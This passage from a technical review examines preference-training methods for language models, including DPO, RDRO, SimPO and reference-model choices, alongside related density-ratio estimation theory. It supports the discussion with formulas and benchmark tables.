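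Takahashi and colleagues prove that RDRO converges to the preferred distribution as data grow, if the model can represent that distribution and the mixture assumption holds. Their error bound is

average of (p − p₊)² ≤ 2/(alpha × μ) × [ lowest achievable loss + terms that shrink as the samples grow ]

where μ is a lower limit on the curvature of the convex function behind the loss. RDRO's bound has no counterpart to the factor of around 10¹²⁰ that DDRO's can contain, so the improvement is vast on paper.

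The bound is less useful than it sounds because it concerns squared differences between probabilities, which are tiny for long responses whatever the policy does. If no response has a probability above 10⁻¹⁰ under either distribution, the average squared error is below 10⁻²⁰ even for an untrained policy. A policy can therefore satisfy the bound while its ratio is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Also, for the logistic loss, μ is positive only if the model ratio has an upper limit. RDRO's gradients encourage such a limit on the training data but don't enforce it elsewhere.

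### Results on two datasets

Takahashi and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models and compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval, adjusting for length. They set alpha to the share of preferred responses in each dataset, 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
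| UF-G | KTO | 5.2% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| UF-G | DDRO | 5.4% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| UF-G | RDRO | 5.6% | 8.9% | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| MIX-14K | DDRO | 5.2% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| MIX-14K | RDRO | 5.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 17.1% |

On UF-G, RDRO was significantly better than both older methods for the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, it was not significantly better than DDRO for any model. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that MIX-14K is easier because it has both a preferred and a non-preferred response to every prompt, while UF-G has only one or the other. That is plausible, but with only two datasets it is hard to know whether this difference or another one between them explains the results.

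Pairwise labels mattered more than the choice between DDRO and RDRO for the Qwen models. With Qwen 3B, DPO trained on the original pairs behind MIX-14K reached 12.4%, compared with 8.8% for RDRO. With Llama 3B, RDRO scored higher, at 12.7% compared with 10.1% for DPO.

RDRO's gradients were sometimes larger than those of KTO or of DDRO with the log-sigmoid function, but they didn't explode, and the log-ratios moved less than under DDRO. The results also changed little with alpha, which is reassuring for anyone choosing a value, since the true share of preferred responses surely varies from prompt to prompt.

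### When good responses are rare

The limit on the target ratio depends on how often the reference model already produces responses that people like. An alpha of 0.39 limits the ratio to about 2.6, and an alpha of 0.5 limits it to 2. These limits are reasonable if 39% or 50% of the reference model's responses, respectively, are good and the aim is to produce only good ones. They are too low for a response that is very rare and far better than the rest.

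D is such a response, with a target ratio of 158 under DPO at beta 1. With alpha at 0.5, RDRO's target probability for D can't exceed 0.002. A ratio of 158 requires alpha to be below about 0.0063. Under the mixture assumption, annotators would then like fewer than one in 158 of the reference model's responses, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about 63 preferred ones to learn from.

A developer could also set alpha to 0.0063 while half of the labels are positive, treating it purely as a tuning parameter. The loss then no longer targets the preferred distribution. If the labels come from Bradley–Terry comparisons between reference samples, as in the earlier comparison of methods, the target ratio for D becomes about 83. But the targets for the four responses imply probabilities that sum to 1.33, so no policy can meet them all. Lowering alpha further brings the target closer to the plain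 ratio of preferred to non-preferred responses, which has no upper bound.

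## What makes a good reference model?

The reference model produces D so rarely that any training method has very little evidence about D. The usual reference is a copy of the starting policy, but the DPO loss works with any model that assigns probabilities to the responses in the data. Changing the reference changes the target policy and can make the ratio easier or harder to estimate.

Choosing a reference model is similar to choosing the noise distribution in noise-contrastive estimation, where a classifier learns to tell data from artificial noise. The noise distribution is the denominator of the density ratio that the classifier estimates.

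### Noise that is far from the data

*Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) analyses a deliberately easy problem. The data and the noise are both normal distributions with variance 1, and their means are a distance R apart. Training has to find the mean of the data, starting with the model equal to the noise, just as a policy starts as a copy of its reference. The loss starts at log 2. At the correct mean, the loss and its curvature both shrink like exp(−R²/8) as R grows. When R is 10, the lowest possible loss is about a millionth.

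The same exponent appears in a standard measure of overlap, the integral of √(p × q), which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for disjoint ones. For these two curves, the overlap is exactly exp(−R²/8), which equals exp(−KL/4) because the KL divergence is R²/2. Only points that are reasonably likely under both distributions can reveal small errors in an estimated ratio, and such points are rare when the overlap is small.

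Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that gradient descent with standard step sizes needs exponentially many steps to get close to the correct mean. The loss curves sharply near the start, which forces the steps to be small, but is almost flat near the answer, where small steps make little progress. The proof assumes unlimited data, so this difficulty adds to the shortage of samples behind the density chasm. One remedy is to give every step the same length, however small the gradient is. In the bell-curve problem, the number of steps then grows only as 1/δ² for an error of δ.

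DPO is less affected by this flatness because it multiplies log-ratios by beta before they enter the logistic function. At a gap of 22 nats between two log-ratios, a pair's update has a weight of about 0.1 when beta is 0.1, but about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ when beta is 1, which corresponds to noise-contrastive estimation.

Noise with the same mean and covariance as the data can also be far from it in high dimensions. Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, studied the common choice of Gaussian noise matched in this way. Their data have d independent coordinates, each with a density proportional to exp(−x⁴/σ⁴), scaled to have variance 1. The overlap with the Gaussian is 0.99 in a single coordinate, but overlaps multiply across coordinates, so with 1,000 of them the total is about 0.00007. They prove that, for a large sample of size n, the mean squared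 error of the fitted parameters grows exponentially with d and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A better optimizer can't remove this error, because even the parameters that fit the sample best have it.

Overlap shrinks with length for text too. In the earlier example of a text made of 1,000 two-way choices, where the two distributions give one option probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the overlap is 0.995 for one choice but 0.006 for the whole text. A reference model can therefore match the preferred responses in length, tone and vocabulary and still have little overlap with their distribution over whole responses.

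### The best noise is not a copy of the data

Noise identical to the data might then seem ideal, and many practitioners have assumed that it is. With ν noise samples for every data sample, such noise gives a mean squared error 1 + 1/ν times the lowest that any unbiased method can reach from the same data. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, show that other noise can do better. They derive the best noise distribution in two limiting cases, when the noise is already very close to the data and when noise samples vastly outnumber data samples. For a model with one parameter, it is

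best noise(x) ∝ p(x) × |g(x)|

where p is the data distribution and g(x) is the score, meaning the rate at which log p(x) changes with the parameter. With several parameters, the absolute value becomes the length of the score vector after multiplication by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the data reveal about each parameter. The formula puts extra noise where a small change in the parameter would change the probabilities most.

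When the unknown parameter is the variance of a bell curve centred at zero, the best noise has a density proportional to p(x) × |x² − variance|, which isn't a bell curve. Chehab and colleagues also searched among bell curves, using equal numbers of data and noise samples, and found that the best one had 3.84 times the variance of the data. According to their error formula, estimating with this noise gives a mean squared error about 31% lower than estimating with noise identical to the data.

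The KL divergence of the data from this noise is only 0.30 nats, despite the factor of 3.84. Moving the reference slightly away from the data thus helps moderately, but moving it far away makes the estimate exponentially worse. The direction also matters, because the best bell curve is broader than the data and so covers the tails, whereas a much narrower one would make the second moment of the ratio infinite.

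The formula makes the best noise even broader for a single two-way choice. The first option then makes up 50% of the noise, whatever its share of the data. For a text of 1,000 such choices with one shared parameter, where the first option makes up 60% of the data, the best noise weights each text by how far its count of first options is from 600. Most of its texts would still have between 569 and 631, whereas a 50:50 reference model typically produces about 500. A reference broad enough to suit a single token can therefore be much too broad for a long response.

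Chehab and colleagues acknowledge that their best noise is hard to use, because computing the score requires the distribution the analyst wants to learn. Their numerical tests also cover only one-parameter models.

### When does the reference model act as noise?

The analogy is close when the reference model writes the responses that annotators judge. *Noise Contrastive Alignment*, or NCA, is a preference-training method built on it. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) starts from the same penalized objective as DPO, and *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) gives the NCA loss for a pair. With u for the implicit reward, it is

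loss = −log σ( u(w) ) − ½ × log σ( −u(w) ) − ½ × log σ( −u(l) )

The first term of the loss uses the preferred response w as data, while the other two use both responses as noise. If both responses were sampled from the reference model, the preferred and rejected responses together are a sample from the reference, so the loss is a form of noise-contrastive estimation with the reference as the noise. When beta is 1, the loss is minimized if the model ratio equals the ratio of preferred to reference probabilities. With this beta, the loss is identical to the RDRO loss with alpha = 1/2, so it has the same ceiling of 2 on the target ratio.

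The analogy between the reference model and a noise distribution is loose when other models wrote the pairs, as in UltraFeedback, the source of much of the evidence below. The labels then contrast preferred responses with rejected ones, and the overlap between the two groups doesn't depend on the reference model. Replacing the reference only changes a constant in each pair's loss, the log of q(w)/q(l), so results about the best noise distribution don't apply directly.

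DPO also differs from noise-contrastive estimation in that its reference affects the result even with unlimited labels. DPO's target policy is a reweighted version of the reference, so a different reference gives a different policy. With unlimited data, noise-contrastive estimation recovers the data distribution from any noise distribution that covers it, so a poor choice only wastes samples. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) notes another difference. Any reasonable language model can already tell real text from noise, so its method trains a model to make the distinction better than the reference does.

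### Does a stronger reference help?

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral model and Tulu 2, on UltraFeedback. It first used a copy of each model as that model's reference and varied beta. In the table, the score is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

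| Beta | Mistral score | Mistral accuracy | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best beta was 0.01 to 0.02, compared with the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for these models. Mistral was most accurate at beta 0.005, where it ranked 70% of pairs correctly, but it wrote worse answers there than at 0.1.

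They then replaced the reference with a stronger model. The columns show the policy's best score with each reference.

| Policy | Own copy | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct was by far the strongest of these models, scoring 34.4% itself, but using it as the reference didn't help Mistral. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the policy. Their Mistral policy and the Mistral reference come from the same base model, and Tulu 2 comes from an earlier Llama model.

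That explanation is plausible, but it is based on four combinations and was proposed after the results were known. With 804 test prompts, each score has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance. Mistral's gain of four points is more convincing. But the reference that produced it is the same size as the policy and scored 20.6% by itself, so a developer could have used the reference instead. The best beta with this reference was 1, which keeps the target policy close to the reference, so some of the gain may come from imitating a better model.

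### Using an already trained policy as the reference

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, get a stronger reference without an outside model. They first train the policy with DPO or with SimPO, which doesn't use a reference model. They then start again from the original policy and train it on the same data, with the first trained version as the reference. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

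| Starting model | DPO, original reference | SimPO, no reference | DPO, DPO-trained reference | DPO, SimPO-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B base | 10.5% | 13.1% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3B instruct | 36.3% | 33.8% | 39.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 7B base | 24.8% | 34.7% | 27.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 7B instruct | 52.2% | 51.7% | 53.3% | 54.6% |

A second round with a trained reference improved on the first round in every case, by 1.1 to 5.0 points. Extra computation doesn't seem to be the reason, because two passes of ordinary DPO gave 11.0% and 35.2% for the two Llama models, compared with 12.5% and 39.3% for the new method with a DPO-trained reference.

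A change in the target doesn't explain the gain well either. If the first round of DPO reached its target at β₁, the new reference would be the old one multiplied by exp(reward/β₁) and normalized. The second round at β₂ would multiply by exp(reward/β₂), so its target would be the same as that of ordinary DPO at a single beta given by

1/beta = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂

For the Qwen base model, the best values were 0.005 and 0.2, which combine to 0.0049. The target is almost unchanged, yet the score rose by 2.6 points. The benefit must therefore come from how training approaches the target, or from the first round not having reached it.

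Pan and colleagues explain it by the weights on the pairs. Let a model's margin on a pair be the log of its probability for the preferred response minus the log of its probability for the rejected one. The size of a DPO update is then

weight = σ( beta × (reference margin − policy margin) )

When the reference is a copy of the policy, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. When the reference has already trained on the data, pairs start with a higher weight if their margin grew in the first round and a lower one if it shrank. Pan and colleagues argue that this gives more weight to examples the policy can learn and less to difficult or contradictory ones. They also split the data in half and found that a reference worked better on the half it had trained on, though the difference was only 0.3 points for one half.

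### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the opposite advice in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They argue that DPO gives too little weight to pairs where the reference model assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one (a negative margin). In their example of what they call premature satisfaction, beta is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The policy is still 2.7 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one, but the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12.

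Such pairs are very common. Yuan and colleagues measured three references built from Llama-3-8B, and even the strongest, a model already trained with SimPO, ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs wrongly. The margins use the probabilities of whole responses, so they favour shorter answers, and a wrong ranking doesn't necessarily mean that the model misjudged quality. If each token has a probability of 0.5, an answer with 100 extra tokens is 69 nats less likely however good it is. Pan and colleagues found that the two lengths in an UltraFeedback pair differ on average by 47% of the longer one. In many of the wrongly ranked pairs, annotators probably preferred the longer answer.

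The remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative. In the example above, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. It also changes which policy minimizes the loss. At beta 1, DPO's optimal policy produces C almost twice as often as D because the reference strongly favours C. With unlimited labels on that pair, the HyPO loss is lowest when D is about 54 times as likely as C. The behaviour that Yuan and colleagues describe as a failure is therefore partly an intended effect of the penalized objective, since the penalty is meant to hold back responses that the reference rarely produces.

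HyPO nevertheless outperformed DPO in a controlled test. With the same starting model, reference and beta, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.8%, against 24.3% for DPO, and it won 55.9% of direct comparisons. The full recipe reached 34.7% by adding a constant margin and using the SimPO-trained model as the reference. Restoring the original reference reduced this to 29.3%, so the choice of reference mattered at least as much as the new loss.

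Pre-DPO lowers the weight of pairs whose labels contradict the reference's ranking, and HyPO raises it, yet both papers report gains. This may be because both methods increase the average size of the updates. Pan and colleagues found higher average weights at the end of training with Pre-DPO, and HyPO's weight on any pair is never lower than DPO's. Neither group tested its method against DPO with all the weights raised equally. Label quality probably matters too. If a label is wrong and the reference's ranking is right, HyPO reinforces the mistake more strongly than DPO does, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

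### Removing the reference model

A developer can also leave the reference out. In the DPO loss, this is the same as using a reference that gives every response equal probability, because a constant cancels when the loss subtracts one log-ratio from the other. The KL divergence from a uniform reference equals a constant minus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. The objective becomes

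maximize E[ r(y) ] + beta × entropy of the policy

which reinforcement learning researchers call maximum entropy reinforcement learning. Its optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)/beta), with no reference probability in front.

A uniform reference has the greatest possible breadth, but it works poorly when there are many bad responses, as there are for a real model. With only four possible responses and a beta of 1, the optimal policy produces D 97% of the time instead of 16%. If we add a million nonsensical responses, each with a reward of −6, the optimal policy writes nonsense 86% of the time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens. The log-ratios also become very large. If a model gives each token of a fluent 200-token response a probability of 0.5, the response has a log-ratio of about 2,000 nats against the uniform reference.

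SimPO avoids the worst of this by making two changes to the loss:

loss = −log σ( beta × log p(w)/|w| − beta × log p(l)/|l| − γ )

Here |w| and |l| are the lengths of the responses in tokens, and γ is a fixed margin. Dividing by length stops responses from scoring higher merely because they are short. *SimPO* (2024) reports that the method consistently outperformed existing ones, including DPO.

These changes seem to matter more than the absence of a reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan removed the reference from DPO without adding anything else. The Mistral policy then scored 12.8%, compared with 16.3% for DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. They also tried using the original model's probability of the response without the prompt as the reference, and the policy scored 13.6%.

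Comparisons of SimPO with DPO give mixed results. Yuan and colleagues found that SimPO led by 3.3 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 for all four models. Pan and colleagues found that it led by 2.6 and 9.9 points on the two base models but trailed by 2.5 and 0.5 points on the two instruct models. The instruct models had written their own training pairs, and the reference most resembles a noise distribution in that case. Pan and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the difference. The two responses in those pairs had more similar lengths, so dividing by length helped less.

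Tuning may account for some of the difference. Yuan and colleagues tried only 0.01 and 0.1 as beta for DPO, while Pan and colleagues tried seven values and found 0.005 best for both base models. In the 2024 study, ORPO, which also uses no reference model, appeared to beat DPO until DPO was given a well-chosen beta.

### Instability without a reference

SimPO trains on a fixed set of responses. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) instead had the policy generate new responses during training and scored them with a reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus divided by response length.

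A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ works well with a KL penalty, but with the entropy bonus, all three models overoptimized at that rate, exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ made training stable for the smallest and largest models. However, the smallest did about as well without the entropy bonus, so its stability didn't come from the bonus. The 2.8-billion model overoptimized even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its starting point.

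Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to the lack of a restoring force. Suppose a strange text has probability 10⁻⁶⁰ under the reference, and the policy drifts until it gives the text probability 10⁻¹⁰. A KL penalty subtracts beta times 115 nats from the text's reward. An entropy bonus instead adds beta times 23 nats, before dividing by length, because the text is still rare. The bonus discourages the policy from repeating itself but doesn't distinguish a rare good answer from rare nonsense.

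To test this, they reversed the sign of the entropy term, which stopped overoptimization at 10⁻⁶ in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The entropy term therefore seems to be one cause of overoptimization, but not the only one. Each setting was run only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could be due to chance.

They suggest that SimPO is more stable because its data are fixed and its margin γ partly replaces the reference. In DPO, the reference margin sets how far apart the policy must move a pair before the update shrinks, while SimPO uses the same distance for every pair. As evidence, they show that the reference margin, averaged over each batch of a DPO run, stays within a narrow range. But this average doesn't show how the margin differs between pairs, and because UltraFeedback has many wrongly ranked pairs, a single number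 can't reproduce what the reference contributes to each of them.

### Closeness, breadth and strength

A reference should be close to the responses the developer wants, and somewhat broader. The theory of noise distributions gives the best support for closeness. Experiments with language models provide less evidence than they could, because they compare references by family or benchmark score. Liu, Liu and Cohan propose KL divergence as a measure of compatibility but consider it hard to estimate. However, averaging exact log-ratios over the policy's own responses can give a usable estimate from a modest sample, so researchers could check whether closeness predicts which references help.

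A stronger reference is useful when it is closer to good responses. Suppose the reference generates the training pairs, and the original reference includes D in about 0.2% of them. If a developer uses DPO's optimal policy at beta 1 as the next reference, D appears in 29% of pairs, and a dataset of 10,000 pairs will include comparisons that D loses. D's log-ratio then has a finite best value, which it usually lacked with the original reference. The gains from trained references on UltraFeedback must have another source, because the pairs there stayed the same.

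A stronger reference can also be too narrow. Repeating the step once more gives a reference that produces D 95% of the time. Nine in ten pairs would then contain D twice and carry no information, and the developer would learn almost nothing about how A, B and C compare. If the reward model had overrated D, the next round would start from that mistake.

Using several references could restore some breadth, depending on how a developer combines them. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a loss that is a weighted average of the DPO losses against each reference. When beta is small, this has nearly the same effect as averaging the references' log-probabilities. If one reference gives a response a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 10⁻⁹, the average of the logs corresponds to a probability of 10⁻⁵. A mixture that draws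 from each reference half the time would produce the response about 5% of the time, so it keeps far more of the breadth.

For a developer with a fixed preference dataset, a copy of the starting policy is a reasonable first reference, as long as the search for beta includes values well below 0.1. A version of the same model that has already been preference-trained is worth trying next. The evidence for using a larger model from another family as the reference is weak. SimPO, which uses no reference model, is a serious alternative on fixed data, but its benchmark scores don't justify dropping the reference when the policy generates its own training responses.

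## Can a large ratio be estimated in smaller steps?

When good responses are far from anything the reference model writes, the target ratio is large, and samples provide little information about it. Statisticians often split a large ratio into smaller ones. For example, a ratio of 1,000 is the product of three ratios of 10, each much easier to estimate than the whole.

### Telescoping

Rhodes and colleagues proposed telescoping density ratio estimation as a way across the density chasm, where a single classifier fails. They place intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on between the numerator p₀ and the denominator p_m, and write

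p₀(x)/p_m(x) = p₀(x)/p₁(x) × p₁(x)/p₂(x) × … × p_m₋₁(x)/p_m(x)

The intermediate densities cancel, so nobody needs a formula for them. Samples are enough. To make a sample from the k-th distribution, Rhodes and colleagues pair a random x₀ from p₀ with a random x_m from p_m and mix them:

x_k = √(1 − α_k²) × x₀ + α_k × x_m

where α_k rises from 0 to 1. For discrete data, they take some components from x₀ and the rest from x_m.

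A separate classifier learns the ratio between each pair of neighbouring distributions using the logistic loss, and the total loss is the unweighted average over classifiers. The classifiers share most of one neural network and differ mainly in their final layers. The sum of their outputs at a point x is the estimated overall log-ratio at x.

The simplest chasm experiment compares two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other. Five mixtures, with α increasing tenfold at each step from 0.00001 to 0.1, would replace one comparison at 13 nats with six at about 1.8 nats each. In the experiment itself, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000.

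Telescoping also worked for estimating mutual information, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Besides the Gaussian test that reached 80 nats, Rhodes and colleagues tested telescoping on pairs of grids of handwritten characters. It accurately estimated the mutual information in this discrete problem, where the true value was about 35 nats.

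Telescoping helps less when the denominator is already a good model of the data. Rhodes and colleagues modelled images of handwritten digits and measured the fit in bits per dimension, where lower is better. With Gaussian noise as the denominator, a single classifier scored 1.96 and telescoping scored 1.39. With a strong neural network as the denominator, both scored 1.09. A reference language model is also a strong model of its data, so telescoping could help less in fine-tuning than it did with Gaussian noise.

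### Each classifier sees only its own step

The classifier for p₁/p₂ trains on samples from p₁ and p₂. But the final estimate evaluates every classifier at the same x, which may come from p₀ and be unlike anything the p₁/p₂ classifier saw in training. Rhodes and colleagues noted this mismatch but found that it did no harm in their experiments. They suspected that the shared network helped.

In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) found that telescoping can give badly wrong estimates when its classifiers are applied to samples unlike their training data. All three inventors of telescoping co-wrote the paper. In a test with two well-separated bell curves and three intermediate distributions, each classifier was accurate on its own training distribution but wrong on samples from the two end distributions. The product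 of the classifiers' estimates was also wrong on those samples.

Their alternative is a single classifier that names the source of each sample, choosing among p, q and one or more auxiliary distributions. It computes a score h for every source and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If training uses equally many samples from each source, the best possible classifier satisfies

log( p(x)/q(x) ) = h_p(x) − h_q(x)

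wherever any of the sources has probability. The auxiliary samples therefore train h_p and h_q directly in the gap between p and q. The table compares estimates in nats.

| Problem | True value | One classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, centres 3 apart | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| Bell curves, centres 4 apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, same mean | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
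| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions, same mean | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

Kato and Teshima designed a corrected loss to counter overfitting, which can make the estimated ratio grow without bound. On the problem with a true value of 100, their loss gave an estimate of 1.6, so the correction evidently doesn't help to measure ratios that are very large.

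These tests suit the method well because the scores were quadratic, as is the log-density of a Gaussian. Srivastava and colleagues also tried heavier-tailed distributions and found errors of up to about 10%. They give no bound on the error, and they say the result depends significantly on the choice of auxiliary distribution.

### Infinitely many steps

With more and more intermediate distributions, the sum of log-ratios becomes an integral. Let p_t move from q at t = 0 to p at t = 1. Then

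log( p(x)/q(x) ) = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt

The quantity inside the integral is called the time score. A network can learn it, but the older training method has to differentiate the network twice, which is slow. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fixing a data point z and adding Gaussian noise to it. Given z, the noisy point has a known Gaussian distribution, so its time score has an exact formula. The unconditional time score at x is the average of these conditional scores over all the data points that could have produced x. Regression with squared error learns averages, so a network trained to predict the conditional scores learns the unconditional one.

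On handwritten digits, Yu and colleagues' method scored 1.26 bits per dimension and took 58 milliseconds per training step, compared with 1.30 and 347 milliseconds for the older method. The speed-up is the firmer result, since they warn that bits per dimension can mislead when the estimated density doesn't sum to 1, and their attempts to correct for this gave unstable answers.

They also bound the error of the estimated density. If a program approximates the integral with K steps, then

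(KL divergence of the estimate from p)² ≤ (average of L²)/(2K²) + 2 × (mean squared error of the time score)

where L limits how fast the time score changes with t. More steps shrink only the first term. The second averages the error over points from p at every value of t, while the network trains at each t on points from p_t. The mismatch that hurts telescoping is therefore still there in principle.

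### Intermediate policies

For text, a policy that has moved only part of the way from the reference to the fine-tuned model is a better source of intermediate samples than any of the recipes. Words can't be averaged, and joining the start of one response to the end of another rarely gives a sensible response. In the four-response example, DPO's optimal policy at beta 2 lies between the reference and the optimal policy at beta 1.

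| Response | Reference | Policy at beta 2 | Policy at beta 1 | Ratio, reference to beta 2 | Ratio, beta 2 to beta 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.434 | 0.235 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.357 | 0.320 | 1.19 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 1.96 | 1.47 | 2.90 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.158 | 14.5 | 10.9 | 158 |

The second moment of the ratio falls from 26 for the single step to 1.3 and 2.6 for the two smaller ones.

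This benefit depends on where the training pairs come from. In iterative DPO, the developer samples new pairs from the latest policy, has them labelled, and uses that policy as the next reference. D appears in few pairs sampled from the original reference, and it usually wins all of those comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs from the beta 2 policy, about 290 compare D with another response. D loses at least one of these comparisons in 87% of such datasets, and the DPO loss then has a finite minimum.

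*Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) describes a precedent in statistics, a version of noise-contrastive estimation in which the fitted model becomes the noise distribution for the next round. The new noise already has every feature the model has learned, so the classifier starts again at chance and must learn the features of the data that the model still lacks. In early simulations, this was more accurate than using fixed noise.

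### Moving the reference on fixed data

A developer can also update the reference without collecting new pairs. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two ways. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ training steps. A soft update sets the reference to a weighted average of the two models' parameters after every step, with weight α on the policy. They argue that the DPO loss flattens during training, so preferred responses that have started losing probability are hard to recover, and that updating the reference restores the curvature.

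The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B. IPO is similar to DPO but uses a squared loss instead of a logistic one.

| Method | Base: fixed | Base: soft | Base: hard | Instruct: fixed | Instruct: soft | Instruct: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

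Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from the SimPO paper. They copied that paper's set-up, but part of the difference could still come from details of training. On Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, they ran both the fixed-reference and updated-reference methods themselves. In those runs, the hard update won more comparisons than it lost in 15 of 18 settings, and the soft update did so in only 10.

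This procedure resembles telescoping only loosely, because it uses the same pairs throughout, while telescoping relies on intermediate samples to fill the gap between the two distributions. Only the weight on each pair changes, and it returns to 0.5 whenever the reference catches up with the policy. These tests set α to 0.6 or 0.8, which keeps the reference within about two steps of the policy, so the weights stay close to 0.5. If the two models were always identical, DPO would increase the difference in log-probability between the responses in each pair without limit, and only the learning rate and the length of training would determine how large it became.

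Unlike changing the reference model in DPO, changing the noise distribution in noise-contrastive estimation doesn't change the training target. Gutmann and colleagues show that if the noise is always the current model, training follows the gradient of ordinary maximum likelihood, up to sampling error, so the target is still the data distribution.

### Resets in long reinforcement learning runs

Reference resets are also part of ProRL, a method for unusually long reinforcement learning runs. In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a team at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, in eight consecutive runs. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's stored state. Extending the first run without a reset caused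 a sharp drop on programming problems. After a reset with no other changes to the settings, scores rose again. Over all eight runs, the model gained 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes the stall to accumulated KL divergence, which comes to dominate the objective, but the experiments don't settle whether this is right. Beta was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 100 nats would lower the objective by only 0.01, while a correct mathematics answer receives a reward of 1. Sudden spikes in the penalty, which the team did see, could still disrupt training. But the team always reset the optimizer together with the reference, and later runs also changed the data, the reward and the number of samples per prompt, so nobody can tell how much the new reference contributed.

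*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same explanation for DPO and shows how to update the reference in TRL, an open-source training library. The explanation fits DPO less well because the DPO loss has no separate penalty that could outgrow the rest of the loss.

### Small steps do not limit the total

After m updates of the reference, the log-ratio of a response against the original model is the sum of its log-ratios over the steps:

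log( p_m(y)/p₀(y) ) = log( p₁(y)/p₀(y) ) + … + log( p_m(y)/p_m₋₁(y) )

If every round of DPO reaches its target, the values of 1/beta add up, as in Pre-DPO, so ten rounds at a conservative beta of 1 are equivalent to one round at 0.1. The accumulation is easier to see in IPO, whose loss with a fixed reference is lowest when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by exactly 1/(2 × beta), or 50 nats at a beta of 0.01. After the reference is reset, reaching the minimum requires another 50 nats.

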